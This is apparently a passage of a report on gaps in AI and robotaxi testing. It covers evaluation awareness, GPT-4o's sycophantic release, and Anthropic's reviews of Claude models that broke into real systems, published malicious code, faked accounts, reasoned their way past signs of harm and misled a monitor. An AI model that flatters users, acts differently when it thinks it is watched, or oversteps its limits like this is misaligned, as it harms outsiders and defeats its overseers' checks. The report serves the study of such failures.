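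The researchers showed three Claude models pairs of sessions, one real and one a simulated re-run. The best model, a pre-release version of Opus 4.5, identified the simulation 62% of the time, but most of the models did worse than the 50% expected from guessing. Even the 62% may partly reflect differences in writing style, because Sonnet 4.5 had produced all the real sessions, while each model judged re-runs it had produced itself.

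The sabotage scenarios were still easy to recognise as tests. The models often described the situation as unusually sensitive or high-stakes. A more realistic environment cannot remove that clue, because the researchers were studying how the models behave in such situations.

The team also counted how often the models mentioned, unprompted, that they might be in a test. The pre-release Opus 4.5 did so in 12.7% of cases without written reasoning and 17.1% with it, compared with 26.5% and 36.3% for Sonnet 4.5. GPT-5 never mentioned a test, but the researchers could not read its chain of thought, so this result is only weak evidence that it did not suspect one.

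How often a model mentions being tested depends on how researchers count repeated attempts. If a model became suspicious, the evaluator could return to an earlier point in the conversation and try a different approach. If the model mentioned a test only in the first of three attempts, the rate for that scenario would be 0% based on the last attempt, 33% averaged across attempts, and 100% if a mention in any attempt counted. Souly and colleagues reported these measures separately.

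The researchers found no confirmed sabotage by any of the four models. They acknowledge that a model that sabotaged research only when it was highly confident it would go undetected could have produced the same result.

### Suspicion in 96% of runs

*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, December 2026) reports on AISI's tests of new models before release. The researchers found that many of the properties that help people monitor AI systems were weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. In 96% of runs in one of these tests, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网.

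A model can consider the possibility that it is being tested without concluding that it is. The figure also needs to be compared with how often the model considers this possibility during similar work in real use. Comparing it with the 17.1% for Opus 4.5 would be misleading, because the scenarios and counting methods may differ.

*Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) describes a research lab's finding that evaluation awareness in Chinese models rose from almost nothing to near American levels within a few months.

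Anthropic's own measurements of Mythos 5.2 come closer to showing how test awareness relates to behaviour. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity reviewed each transcript from an automated audit, and a judge scored the transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that signs of test awareness were connected to a concrete choice the model made. The share of transcripts scoring 6 or more was 43% for Mythos 5.2, 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5.

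In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a post on the forum LessWrong, cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how much the model's awareness of being tested changed its behaviour, or in which direction. The objection is fair, because a judge can connect awareness to a choice without knowing what the model would otherwise have chosen. That choice may also be only to mention the test, which is very different from choosing to behave better because of it.

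### When recognition does no harm

A model may behave the same way whether or not it recognises a test. If f₁ and f₂ in the formula are equal, the test gives the right failure rate however often the model recognises it. Souly and colleagues saw models mention a possible test, carry on with the task, and later reason confidently as though the situation were real. In its constitution for Claude, Anthropic also asks the model to behave consistently whether or not it thinks it is being tested.

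But a good test result cannot show that this has worked. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) recounts that after Mythos 5 attacked real people's software during an AISI test, Anthropic and AISI disagreed about why newer models behaved better. Either better training or greater awareness of being tested could explain a lower failure rate in the same kind of test.

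Awareness of being tested can also make a model's behaviour worse. A model that believes it is in a simulation may disregard harm to the people in it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes Claude models that broke into real systems after being told they were in a simulation. In such cases f₁ is higher than f₂, and a test may overstate the failure rate in ordinary use.

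In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) advise against dismissing bad behaviour in a test just because the model may have believed it was being tested. They found that Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for concluding that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Its answers to direct questions were therefore a poor guide to the assumptions in its reasoning while it worked.

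Another objection is that many of the clues are superficial. The results with Claude Code support this for ordinary programming tasks, where a better environment left the models with few clues. The results are less encouraging for tests of rare and dangerous situations. Souly and colleagues also expect more capable models to recognise such scenarios more easily.

Finally, a model might suspect a test everywhere. If t and u are equal, failure rates don't differ even when suspicion has a large effect on behaviour. Souly and colleagues argue similarly that if a model meets the same sensitive requests in real use as in a test, it should be just as suspicious there, and the test will still be representative.

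GPT-5.2, by contrast, mentioned an alignment test in its reasoning at least 67 times as often in alignment tests as in real use. The 96% for Mythos 5.2 would be reassuring only if the rate were about as high in comparable real work. Even then, the suspicion might not last. A test may be over in an hour, but an assistant that works in a company for months will see payments clear and colleagues act on its reports, which is good evidence that its situation is real.

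For the study behind *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, AISI interviewed 25 people from AI companies, government, universities and non-profit organisations. The interviewees disagreed about whether scenarios staged to bring out misalignment provide meaningful evidence.

### How to show an effect on behaviour

Runs in which a model mentioned a test may differ in other ways from runs in which it did not, so comparing them may not isolate the effect of the model's suspicion. In the AISI case study, models mentioned a test more often on safety-related research tasks than on general research tasks, and some models also refused the safety-related tasks more often. The content of the request could have caused both the suspicion and the refusals.

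A better experiment would change a clue at random and leave the task alone. The refund agent's developers could give half of their tickets ordinary order numbers and the other half numbers beginning with "TEST". Suppose the agent takes 20% of the ordinary tickets for tests and 80% of the marked ones, and its failure rates are 4% and 2.5%. The mark raised recognition by 60 percentage points and lowered failures by 1.5 points, so the estimated effect of recognition is

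f₂ − f₁ = (4% − 2.5%) / (0.8 − 0.2) = 2.5 percentage points.

If the agent mistakes 5% of real conversations for tests, its failure rate on the ordinary tickets is lower than its real failure rate by (0.20 − 0.05) × 2.5, or about 0.4 percentage points. The developers could then decide whether an error of that size matters.

This estimate assumes that the mark affects behaviour only through recognition. An order number probably meets that condition better than an exam-style layout, which might prompt more careful answers even if the agent doesn't recognise the test. The developers could repeat the experiment with an unrelated clue to see whether the estimate stays about the same. They also need a good way to measure whether the agent recognises the test while it is working. Asking it afterwards and counting how often it mentions being tested are both imperfect.

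Detecting a change in rare failures would require a much larger experiment. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 4% to 2.5% at the usual 5% significance level, the developers would need about 2,200 tickets in each group. To detect a fall from two failures in 10,000 tickets to one, they would need about 235,000 per group.

Researchers can also suppress a model's internal representations of evaluation awareness, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview. In about 29% of the main behavioural tests, the company had found internal signs that the model recognised the test without mentioning it in its written reasoning. Suppressing the representations made some alignment measures worse, which suggests that awareness had made the original results look better. But interfering with a network can damage its behaviour for unrelated reasons, so researchers should also suppress other signals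 of similar strength and compare the results. The method would underestimate the effect of awareness if it left some of the recognition intact.

Santos-Grueiro's experiments show that a model can hold information about which setting it is in without that information controlling its behaviour. The experiments used open-weight models with deliberately planted faults, such as writing insecure code only in response to a trigger. Further training made it harder for a small classifier to identify the setting from a model's internal activity, and this reduced the faults without measurably reducing the models' usefulness. In some cases the fault faded even though the classifier could still identify the setting. The method was not dependable, and in some runs the fault came back as the researchers increased the pressure.

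## Incidents that language model testing had not foreseen

After a failure, a developer can review its tests to work out why they gave no warning. Two companies have done this publicly and in detail. OpenAI explained how an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users got through review in April 2025. Anthropic investigated four incidents, disclosed between July and September 2026, in which Claude models attacked real computer systems during security tests.

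### An update that flattered its users

When OpenAI updates the models behind ChatGPT, as it does regularly, staff try out many small changes to the training separately, combine the promising ones and test the resulting model. In the April 2025 update to GPT-4o, they wanted to make better use of user feedback, the model's memory of earlier conversations and fresher data. The new model turned out to be sycophantic, which means it tried too hard to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

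Before the release, automated tests measured the model's maths, coding, conversation, personality and general usefulness, and the results were generally good. Safety tests mostly covered direct harm that a malicious user could cause, but also included questions about subjects such as suicide. In an A/B test, OpenAI gave the new model to a small number of users and recorded their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their preferences between pairs of answers and how they used it. These users seemed to like the model. Experienced staff also talked to it, and some thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly reported sycophancy.

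None of the release tests tracked sycophancy, although OpenAI's published rules for its models discourage it and staff had discussed the risk for some time. The company had to decide whether to trust good test results or a vague worry from some of its experts. It released the model and later called this the wrong decision.

One of the changes was a new training signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes that this and the other changes together weakened the main signal that had been holding sycophancy in check. A larger A/B test would probably not have helped. If training favours answers that people approve of and the test also counts approval, the score will rise whether the model has become more helpful or more flattering. The test was also a poor guide to how people would feel later. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter account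 from the same week, OpenAI blamed itself for relying too much on short-term feedback.

The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone on Friday. OpenAI watched early use and feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday it could see that something was wrong. Late that night the company changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the problem. On Monday it began rolling back to the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The faulty model was in use for about five days, including about three before the first fix.

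That was quick, partly because flattery is easy to see in a conversation. But 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, so even a few days exposed many people to it. OpenAI did not estimate how many received harmful advice. Flattery does more damage when the decision is serious, such as whether to leave a marriage. OpenAI said that people had begun asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier, and that this had not been a primary focus of its work.

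Afterwards OpenAI began adding sycophancy tests to its release process. It said that problems with personality, reliability or deception could now block a release, even if the only evidence was its testers' judgement. It also said it might let volunteers try some updates early.

Giving the testers' judgment more weight is reasonable, but one case is not enough to judge how reliable they are. Suppose they feel uneasy about five updates and only one turns out badly. Blocking all five would stop four harmless updates along with the bad one. A less drastic response to a vague worry is to look for its cause. In April 2025, for example, staff could have read a few hundred conversations from the A/B test before deciding.

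### Security tests that reached real systems

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a sealed test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Anthropic then searched 141,006 of its own security test runs for similar incidents. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the search began on 23 July and had found three incidents by the next day. Anthropic found a fourth in August, in transcripts that the first search had missed.

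All four incidents happened in exercises built by the same outside partner. In each exercise, a model had to break into a machine on a fictional network and find a hidden piece of information. Anthropic told the model that it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the internet open. Anthropic also didn't specify in the instructions which systems were off limits. The company ran the models without the filters that block cyberattacks in its public products, because it wanted to measure what the models could do. Each run lasted between 10 and 34 hours.

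| Model | What it did | How its reasoning described the target | How the run ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Opus 4.6 | Entered an outside party's system and read one person's personal information | Part of the exercise | It used up its budget |
| Opus 4.7 (four runs) | Entered a real company's system, then copied and altered user data | A real company taking part in the exercise | It lost access |
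| Mythos 5 | Published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed, then entered a security company's database | Part of a simulation | It ran out of time |
| Internal research model | Entered an unrelated organisation's system and copied files | Part of a replica of the internet, until it recognised a real company | It stopped |

Nobody noticed these incidents at the time. By the end of July, Anthropic had reached two of the three organisations affected by the first three incidents, and neither had detected the activity. The Opus 4.6 run took place in January and stayed in the company's records for about seven months before anyone found it. Nobody was watching these test runs closely, whereas hundreds of millions of people could see GPT-4o's flattery. Time to detection, which was part of the harm formula for the refund agent, can therefore vary widely.

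### How Anthropic's explanation changed

Anthropic at first described the incidents as "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". A harness is the software that runs a model during a test. In Anthropic's view, the models had mistaken real systems for parts of the exercise because the company had told them there was no internet access. It criticised how far Mythos 5 had gone, but was somewhat reassured that the internal research model, the newest of the three, had stopped on its own after recognising a real target.

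A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also described two faults in the models themselves. The models might have interpreted evidence in a way that let them keep believing they were in a simulation, and they were willing to do harm to complete a narrow task. The company had not yet determined whether the models had knowingly disregarded signs that the systems were real.

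On 9 September, Anthropic withdrew its original explanation. It now thought it should not have based strong claims about the models' beliefs on their written reasoning. After further experiments, it concluded that the incidents showed biased reasoning and recklessness, both of which it had seen before in milder forms. In a business test, for example, Claude Fable 5 had found excuses for fixing prices after describing the practice as unethical.

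By then, the research model also looked less cautious than a single lucky run had suggested. Anthropic had gone back to the moment when it stopped and replayed the next few steps many times, and the model stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of the replays. If every ten actions gave it another independent 5.5% chance of stopping, it would have had about a 43% chance of stopping within 100 actions. If it tended to make the same decision each time, it might have carried on indefinitely. Anthropic does not know which is closer to the truth.

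### Reading the same evidence in and out of context

To test for biased reasoning, Anthropic took the results that Mythos 5 had received from its tools during the incident and showed them, one at a time, to separate copies of the same model. Each copy judged whether a result came from a real or simulated system. The company did the same for the research model, using the part of the run in which that model was trying to find out whether the internet was real.

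| Model | Evidence it treated as real during the run | Evidence it judged real when shown separately |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 1% | 79% |
| Internal research model | 31% | 66% |

During the incident, Mythos 5 described 72% of the results as part of the simulation and did not address whether the other 27% were real or simulated. It could recognise signs of a real system, but it rarely did so while working on the task.

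The comparison is not completely fair to the model, because the separate copies had to answer a direct question that the model in the run could ignore. The copies also lacked the earlier context, including Anthropic's statement that there was no internet access, which was a good reason to expect a simulation. A careful reasoner might start with odds of 1,000 to 1 in favour of a simulation and dismiss the first few signs of a real system. But if each sign is twice as likely to appear on the real internet as in a simulation, ten independent signs would multiply the odds of a real system by 2¹⁰ = 1,024, making the two possibilities about equally likely, and Mythos 5 saw far more than ten.

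The signs were not independent, because a sufficiently elaborate simulation would produce all of them. Mythos 5 never systematically tested whether it was using such a simulation or the real internet, though it could have tried. The research model did run tests but still reached the wrong conclusion.

Stronger evidence comes from experiments in which Anthropic edited the transcript and let Mythos 5 continue from there. Just before the model committed to publishing the malicious software, Anthropic added signs that the system was real. The model then said the target might be real in 88% of replays, up from about 11%, but it still acted outside its test environment about 45% of the time, much as before. If the main cause had been a mistaken belief that the target was not real, weakening that belief should have made more difference.

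An unambiguous message that the system was on the public internet stopped the model from publishing the software by its original route, but in 22% of replays the model still looked for a simulated way to publish it.

The model's answers also depended on things irrelevant to the truth. It acknowledged possible harm in 27% of cases when the researchers described the question as a private note that its operators would not read, compared with 13% otherwise. When it admitted some chance of real harm and the researchers asked why it was continuing, it took back the admission in 56% of cases and stopped or limited its actions in only 7%. Anthropic also examined the model's internal activity and found hints of unstated doubts, but considers that evidence inconclusive by itself.

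### Recklessness and permission to stop

Anthropic uses "recklessness" to mean persisting with a task even when this could cause harm. In one experiment, researchers reminded Mythos 5 to deal only with the systems named in its task. The model stopped 90% of the time when the reminder came immediately before its next action, but only 40% of the time when it had taken three more turns since the reminder. A short test would have made the reminder look much more effective than it would be in a run lasting a day.

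Opus 4.7 had a different problem. When asked during the attack, it said in 75% of cases that it had permission to be there, but when Anthropic then asked who had granted that permission, it conceded every time that it had none. A test of whether it could recognise real systems would not have exposed this fault, because when asked during the attack, it said in 89% of cases that its target was a real company.

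In replays, Opus 4.7 interacted with the real company's system about 69% of the time. Adding a record of a long-established business made almost no difference. A notice forbidding access reduced the rate to about 23%, and most of the remaining interactions were to read pages or data. A direct instruction from the operator reduced the rate to zero.

The tests had also made it hard for some models to stop. The research model lost its target when the machine shut down automatically partway through the run. When the researchers replayed that part with a clear way to give up without penalty, the model gave up within four turns every time. The early version of Opus 4.6 had accidentally made its own target unreachable and tried to abandon the task, but the command didn't work. It tried seven more times. Anthropic is less concerned about this incident than about the others, though the model never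 questioned whether it had permission to enter the systems it attacked.

### Training in simulations

Anthropic suggests that training may have inclined its models to assume they were in a simulation. Many training environments are simulations, so this assumption is usually right during training, and a model may learn to make it whenever it is unsure. This resembles label shift, because the systems a model encounters are usually simulated in training but usually real after release.

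In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's reinforcement learning episodes, the model wrote that it was in a simulation while justifying reckless, dishonest or destructive actions. These episodes were concentrated in tasks that used websites and applications, and in some of them a fault had made the intended solution unavailable. In one episode, the model had no payment card of its own, so it bought a ticket with a colleague's card, reasoning that it was in a sandbox anyway.

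The rate of this reasoning fell during training, so training does not seem to have consistently rewarded it. On the tasks where it was most common, the rate late in training was 0.21% for Opus 5 and 0.14% for Mythos 5, even though Opus 5 behaved better in later tests of similar situations. Anthropic found no single cause, though its comparison of two versions of Mythos 5 suggests that more alignment environments would have helped.

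Even a correct belief that it was in a simulation would not make a model's behaviour harmless. A model that can't reliably tell a simulation from real use should avoid attacking anything that might belong to an outsider. The refund agent, for instance, should not issue a payment it knows to be wrong just because the order number looks like a test.

### Why the tests had missed it

Anthropic had never tested a security exercise where the signs of simulation and reality were mixed and the task had no permitted solution. Either condition could easily arise alone, since security exercises often include realistic details and test machines sometimes fail. A pairwise covering array would have included a test with both conditions, but only if someone had already listed them as factors.

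The length of the runs may also have mattered. The Mythos 5 run contained nearly 1,900 actions, and the model became less willing to acknowledge possible harm as it went on. Shortly after it committed to publishing the software, it acknowledged possible harm in up to about 88% of its answers to the researchers' questions, but by the time it succeeded, it did so in almost none. Anthropic is now adapting its tests to cover runs of thousands of turns, impossible tasks and groups of models working together.

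These incidents happened during testing, so the evidence was in the company's records. But Anthropic had generally reviewed only a sample of its evaluation transcripts, automatically and after the runs had finished. Reviewing all of them might not have been enough. When the company later tried one of its monitors on the Mythos 5 incident, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the actions. It treated the activity as allowed because of the model's repeated statements that everything was simulated, and Anthropic had been misled in much the same way in July. When the researchers removed the model's reasoning from the transcript, the monitor flagged about half of the actions.

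The company has since asked outside partners who test unreleased models with reduced safeguards to check that the test environment is sealed, confirm that the task is solvable and watch the run as it happens. It also asked them to state what the model may and may not touch, and to phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", instead of claims that might be false.

These rules should make the tests safer, but they also remove the conditions that exposed the fault. A customer may well give an agent an impossible task and say nothing about its limits. Anthropic has therefore added simulated exercises that recreate these conditions to its pre-release testing.

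### Repeating the incident in a simulation

For one of those exercises, Anthropic built variations on the original incidents, each solvable only by going outside the permitted limits. A second model controlled the environment. Across 150 runs, the company counted how often each model took at least one severely harmful action, such as faking an identity, deceiving a person, planting malicious software or breaking into an outsider's system.

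| Model | Runs with a severely harmful action |
|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 82% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% |
| Opus 5 | 31% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% |
| Opus 4.6 | 21% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% |

Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5 did far better than Mythos 5 but no better than Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6. Opus 4.7 and an early version of Opus 4.6 had both attacked real systems. The differences of about ten points between the two pairs are roughly what chance could produce in 150 runs, so they are not good evidence that the newer models are worse. But a model that scores 22% in this exercise can still cause a real incident.

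Anthropic doubts that the percentages are accurate estimates of real behaviour. The model controlling the environment was meant to provoke misconduct, which probably raised the rates. The results also depend on details of how that model worked, so they may not rank the tested models precisely.

A more basic problem is that the environment was fake. In every run with a severely harmful action, the model had correctly concluded that something about the situation was simulated. Mythos 5 treated the whole environment as simulated in 76% of its harmful runs. In the other 24%, it accepted that the computers were real but decided that the people were bots or actors. A language model did write the people's messages, and they may have read that way. It is hard to tell from an exercise like this whether a model reasoned badly or correctly spotted a fake, and the company did not repeat its detailed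 analysis of biased reasoning on these runs.

Even an accurate percentage would not give the failure rate in use, which also depends on how often people set an impossible task with unclear limits. Anthropic does not know how often they do. At a rate of 31%, there would be about one severe action in 320,000 tasks if one task in 100,000 were of this kind, and about one in 3,200 if one in 1,000 were.

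Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody asks the model to attack anything, and its filters for public products would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth. But in a separate exercise, some models also tried to push past limits in work unrelated to security. The company gave models ordinary software tasks that they could not complete without testing or breaking the boundary of a simulated sandbox. Mythos 5 tried to cross the boundary in 59% of runs, Opus 5 in 15% and Mythos 5.1 in none. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as the most willing of its models to do this, but by its own figures the older Sonnet 4.6 tried in 70% of runs.

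### Checks by outsiders

Most of this evidence comes from Anthropic, which has an interest in how people judge its models. Anthropic published the Mythos 5 transcript so that others could examine it. It also signed an agreement for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, to investigate all four incidents. Anthropic promised METR wide access to transcripts and allowed its own employees to share confidential information. The agreement initially ran for eight weeks and could be extended.

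A search in early December 2026 found no published METR report on the incidents. METR has published other work on Anthropic since the agreement. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based solely on the company's own risk report. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) is about how much AI is speeding up the company's research. METR had much greater access for that assessment, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so wide access for an investigator does not guarantee that the public can check the findings.

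Some outside evidence comes from a separate incident during an AISI security exercise. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise's intended limits in nine of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. In the most serious case, AISI (2026) reported, the model submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept it.

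AISI had deliberately given the model internet access, so a misconfiguration like the one in Anthropic's tests cannot explain what happened. When Järviniemi and colleagues repeated the exercise in simulation, the problems were particularly prominent in Mythos 5, but models from other companies showed similar results.

### How common such gaps are

A single incident is enough to show that a company's tests had a gap, but it is much harder to tell how many other gaps there are or how often they lead to harm. Anthropic's first search covered 141,006 runs from security tests in which a model might have had internet access. It found six runs with break-ins, or about one in 23,500. A later search of roughly 481 million transcripts confirmed seven such runs, or about one in 69 million, but it included many transcripts from other kinds of work, many of which probably gave the model no opportunity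 to break into anything. Neither rate is an estimate of how often Claude would break into a system while working for a customer.

All four incidents depended on internet access that the same partner's test environments should have blocked, so they are closer to one discovery than to four independent ones. The later search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. This is some reassurance, but the search would have missed any harmful run that neither its first filter nor the model reviewing the results could recognise.

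Published cases are a selected sample, because somebody has to notice the failure and the company has to decide to report it. Anthropic started looking only after OpenAI disclosed its own incident. A company with no published incidents may have better models, or it may not have searched its records. To estimate how common these failures are, companies would have to review random samples of their records with monitors already tested on known failures, and publish the results even when they found nothing.

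## Robotaxis: a record of failures found on public roads

Makers of language models largely choose which of their failures to publish, but companies that run driverless cars in the United States must report crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator, and file a public report when they find a safety defect. Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company, Alphabet, has released its system in stages over several years. Its cars crash much less often than human drivers do, but they have failed repeatedly in a few uncommon situations.

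### From test tracks to freeways

Waymo began in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project. Some of its early evidence came from simulated reconstructions of fatal crashes and from tests of how well the car avoided collisions. Waymo (2023) listed these studies in its report on its first million miles with no human driver, which included two collisions serious enough to report to the police. Paoletto (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* that the company still begins an expansion with trials on closed courses, then tests in phases on public roads, at first with trained staff behind the wheel.

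Driverless service for the public started in Phoenix in 2020, San Francisco in 2022, Los Angeles in 2023 and, on a limited scale, Austin in 2024. These dates come from *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), a research summary from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund. By November 2026 Waymo was operating in 15 metropolitan areas, or 13 according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026). It had opened freeway service in five of them.

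Each step widened the operating domain. A new city brings different street layouts, weather and driving habits. Freeways bring higher speeds and make it harder to stop safely. A car whose software can't handle a situation can usually pull over on a city street, but it may cause a crash if it stops in a freeway lane.

### Crash rates compared with human drivers

Eric Teoh and colleagues at IIHS studied robotaxi crashes from 2021 to 2024. Companies must report even minor crashes, while human drivers leave about half of theirs unreported, so the researchers had to decide which robotaxi crashes an ordinary person would have reported to the police. They kept 22% of the 736 crashes that happened on public roads with the automation engaged. Waymo cars with no human driver were in 64 of these crashes over about 50 million miles.

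Waymo's robotaxis had 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68% fewer than the 4.06 for human drivers in the same places and years, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). With only 64 Waymo crashes, chance alone could put the true difference anywhere from about 60% to 76%. Waymo's rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco. It was 4% higher in Austin, where Waymo had driven relatively little.

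Waymo's own figures cover more driving. Waymo (2026) reported in September that, over about 270 million driverless miles, its cars had 93% fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers would have had. The company also claims 82% fewer injury crashes overall and 95% fewer serious ones. An earlier peer-reviewed analysis, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), matched the human figures to Waymo's vehicle types, road types and locations.

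The IIHS result depends on the researchers' judgement about which crashes people would report. Even if they had wrongly excluded as many of Waymo's driverless crashes as they included, Waymo's rate would be 2.56 per million miles, 37% below the human rate. Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests that the differences between cities may come from inconsistent police reporting. It also considers human drivers far too low a standard; the human average includes people who are drunk or half asleep.

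TechSpot also notes that Waymo drives on slower roads and covers nearly half its miles without passengers. An empty car has no occupants to injure, which affects the injury figures more than the number of crashes. Quartz (2026) adds that the cars use only roads Waymo mapped in advance, and that the worst crashes are too rare to judge, as Kalra and Paddock's calculation implied.

These objections cast more doubt on the exact percentages than on the conclusion that Waymo's cars crash less often in the places where they drive. The figures are weaker evidence of how the cars would perform in new conditions. Waymo describes its human benchmarks as rates for surface streets, so comparisons with them don't test its freeway driving. The IIHS data also end in 2024, before Waymo installed the software that caused its trouble with school buses.

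### Stopped school buses

When an American school bus stops with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, drivers generally have to stop, because children may be crossing. In the autumn of 2025, some of Waymo's cars stopped or slowed for a bus and then drove past it too soon.

Waymo explained the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its software already had a feature that kept the car from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. The fault began with a release dated 20 August, which changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. The software could then misclassify a car waiting for a school bus as blocking it, and drive the car on to clear the road. A test could have exposed the fault only if it included a stopped bus and kept the car waiting long enough for this error to occur.

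Most of the fleet had the faulty software by mid-September. Waymo's monitoring recorded the first known case on 22 September, and in October its engineers found the cause while investigating a rise in such events. They installed a fix between 5 and 17 November. In December the company issued a software recall for 3,067 vehicles, all of which already had the fix. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations connected with the fault and no collisions.

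Years of expanding city by city gave little protection here, because Waymo sent the update to cars in places it already served. Every new version is being deployed for the first time, even on streets where earlier versions have driven.

The Austin school district, whose buses carry cameras, had documented 19 violations by Waymo cars by late November. NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* reports that a student was still in the road during one. Five happened after Waymo reassured the district about its software updates in a letter of 5 November, according to Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*. Some of those five may have involved cars that did not yet have the fix, but that cannot explain the violations in January, by which time Education Week (2026) was reporting 23 in Austin and nine in Atlanta.

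One of the January cases had a different cause. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents, described it in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). An empty Waymo was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. It then sent a remote assistant in Michigan a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out. A software fix for the original fault would not have prevented this, because the assistant made the mistake. Five vehicles with human drivers also passed the bus.

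Axios reported in *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) that Waymo had said its November update made its cars better than human drivers around school buses. The five human drivers in Austin make this plausible, but confirming it requires knowing how many stopped buses the cars encountered, as well as how many violations they committed.

The NTSB investigation was still open at its last public update, in March 2026. In November NHTSA began reviewing whether the fix was adequate, though the review is not a finding of fault. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that the review covers 2,895 vehicles and that most of the incidents the agency had identified happened after Waymo finished installing the fix. Waymo says it has had no such citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says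 Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026). Both agencies are also investigating a January 2026 case in which a Waymo struck a child near a school in Santa Monica, California.

### Closed freeways and police signals

Waymo's freeway problems have lasted longer. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes 13 times Waymo cars entered construction zones in the spring of 2026. In Phoenix, one car drove past ramp closure signs on 11 April and five did so on 19 April. Waymo restricted its freeway driving until it had improved how it tracked and responded to closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that marked a closed lane. They failed to recognise the construction zone, or gave more weight to avoiding other hazards, or both.

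All 13 entries happened on three days. The cars shared the same software, so the seven entries on 18 May are closer to one discovery than to seven, although each one put road workers at risk.

Waymo took its cars off freeways again, recalled 3,871 vehicles and changed the software to recognise construction zones better and slow down near them. It began returning cars to freeways on 25 June, but not every car had the update until 29 June. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports from the recall documents that eight more incidents occurred in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and another three on 9 November.

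*Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that Waymo released another update on 6 November to reduce the cars' exposure to closed lanes. If the recall documents give the right date for the last three cases, that update did not stop the problem. However, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) describes three cars entering a closure on Route 101 near Burlingame on 5 November, the day before the update. The two accounts may describe different events, or one of the dates may be wrong.

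On 6 November a Waymo also tried to pass highway patrol officers in San Francisco during a traffic break, in which police cars weave slowly across all the lanes to hold traffic back. In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, Hogan says that despite never having heard of the practice before moving to California, it was clear from the flashing lights that passing would be a bad idea. Drivers deal with many such situations by guessing what other people want, and it is hard to list them all for a test.

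The DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety". The order became public six days later, and Waymo suspended its freeway service in the other states too. On 19 November it filed two more recalls, each covering 4,488 vehicles. One concerned closed freeway lanes, and the other followed a collision in which a car had obeyed an officer's hand signals until something briefly hid the officer from view.

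| Recall | Fault | Vehicles | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Drove past stopped school buses | 3,067 | Software update; NHTSA is reviewing whether it was adequate |
| May 2026 | Slowed for flood water, then drove into it | 3,791 | Limits on where and when the cars drive, as an interim measure |
| June 2026 | Entered freeway construction zones | 3,871 | Software update; similar incidents followed |
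| November 2026 | Entered closed freeway lanes | 4,488 | No freeway driving while Waymo works on a fix |
| November 2026 | Responded wrongly to officers directing traffic | 4,488 | Software update, completed on 6 November |

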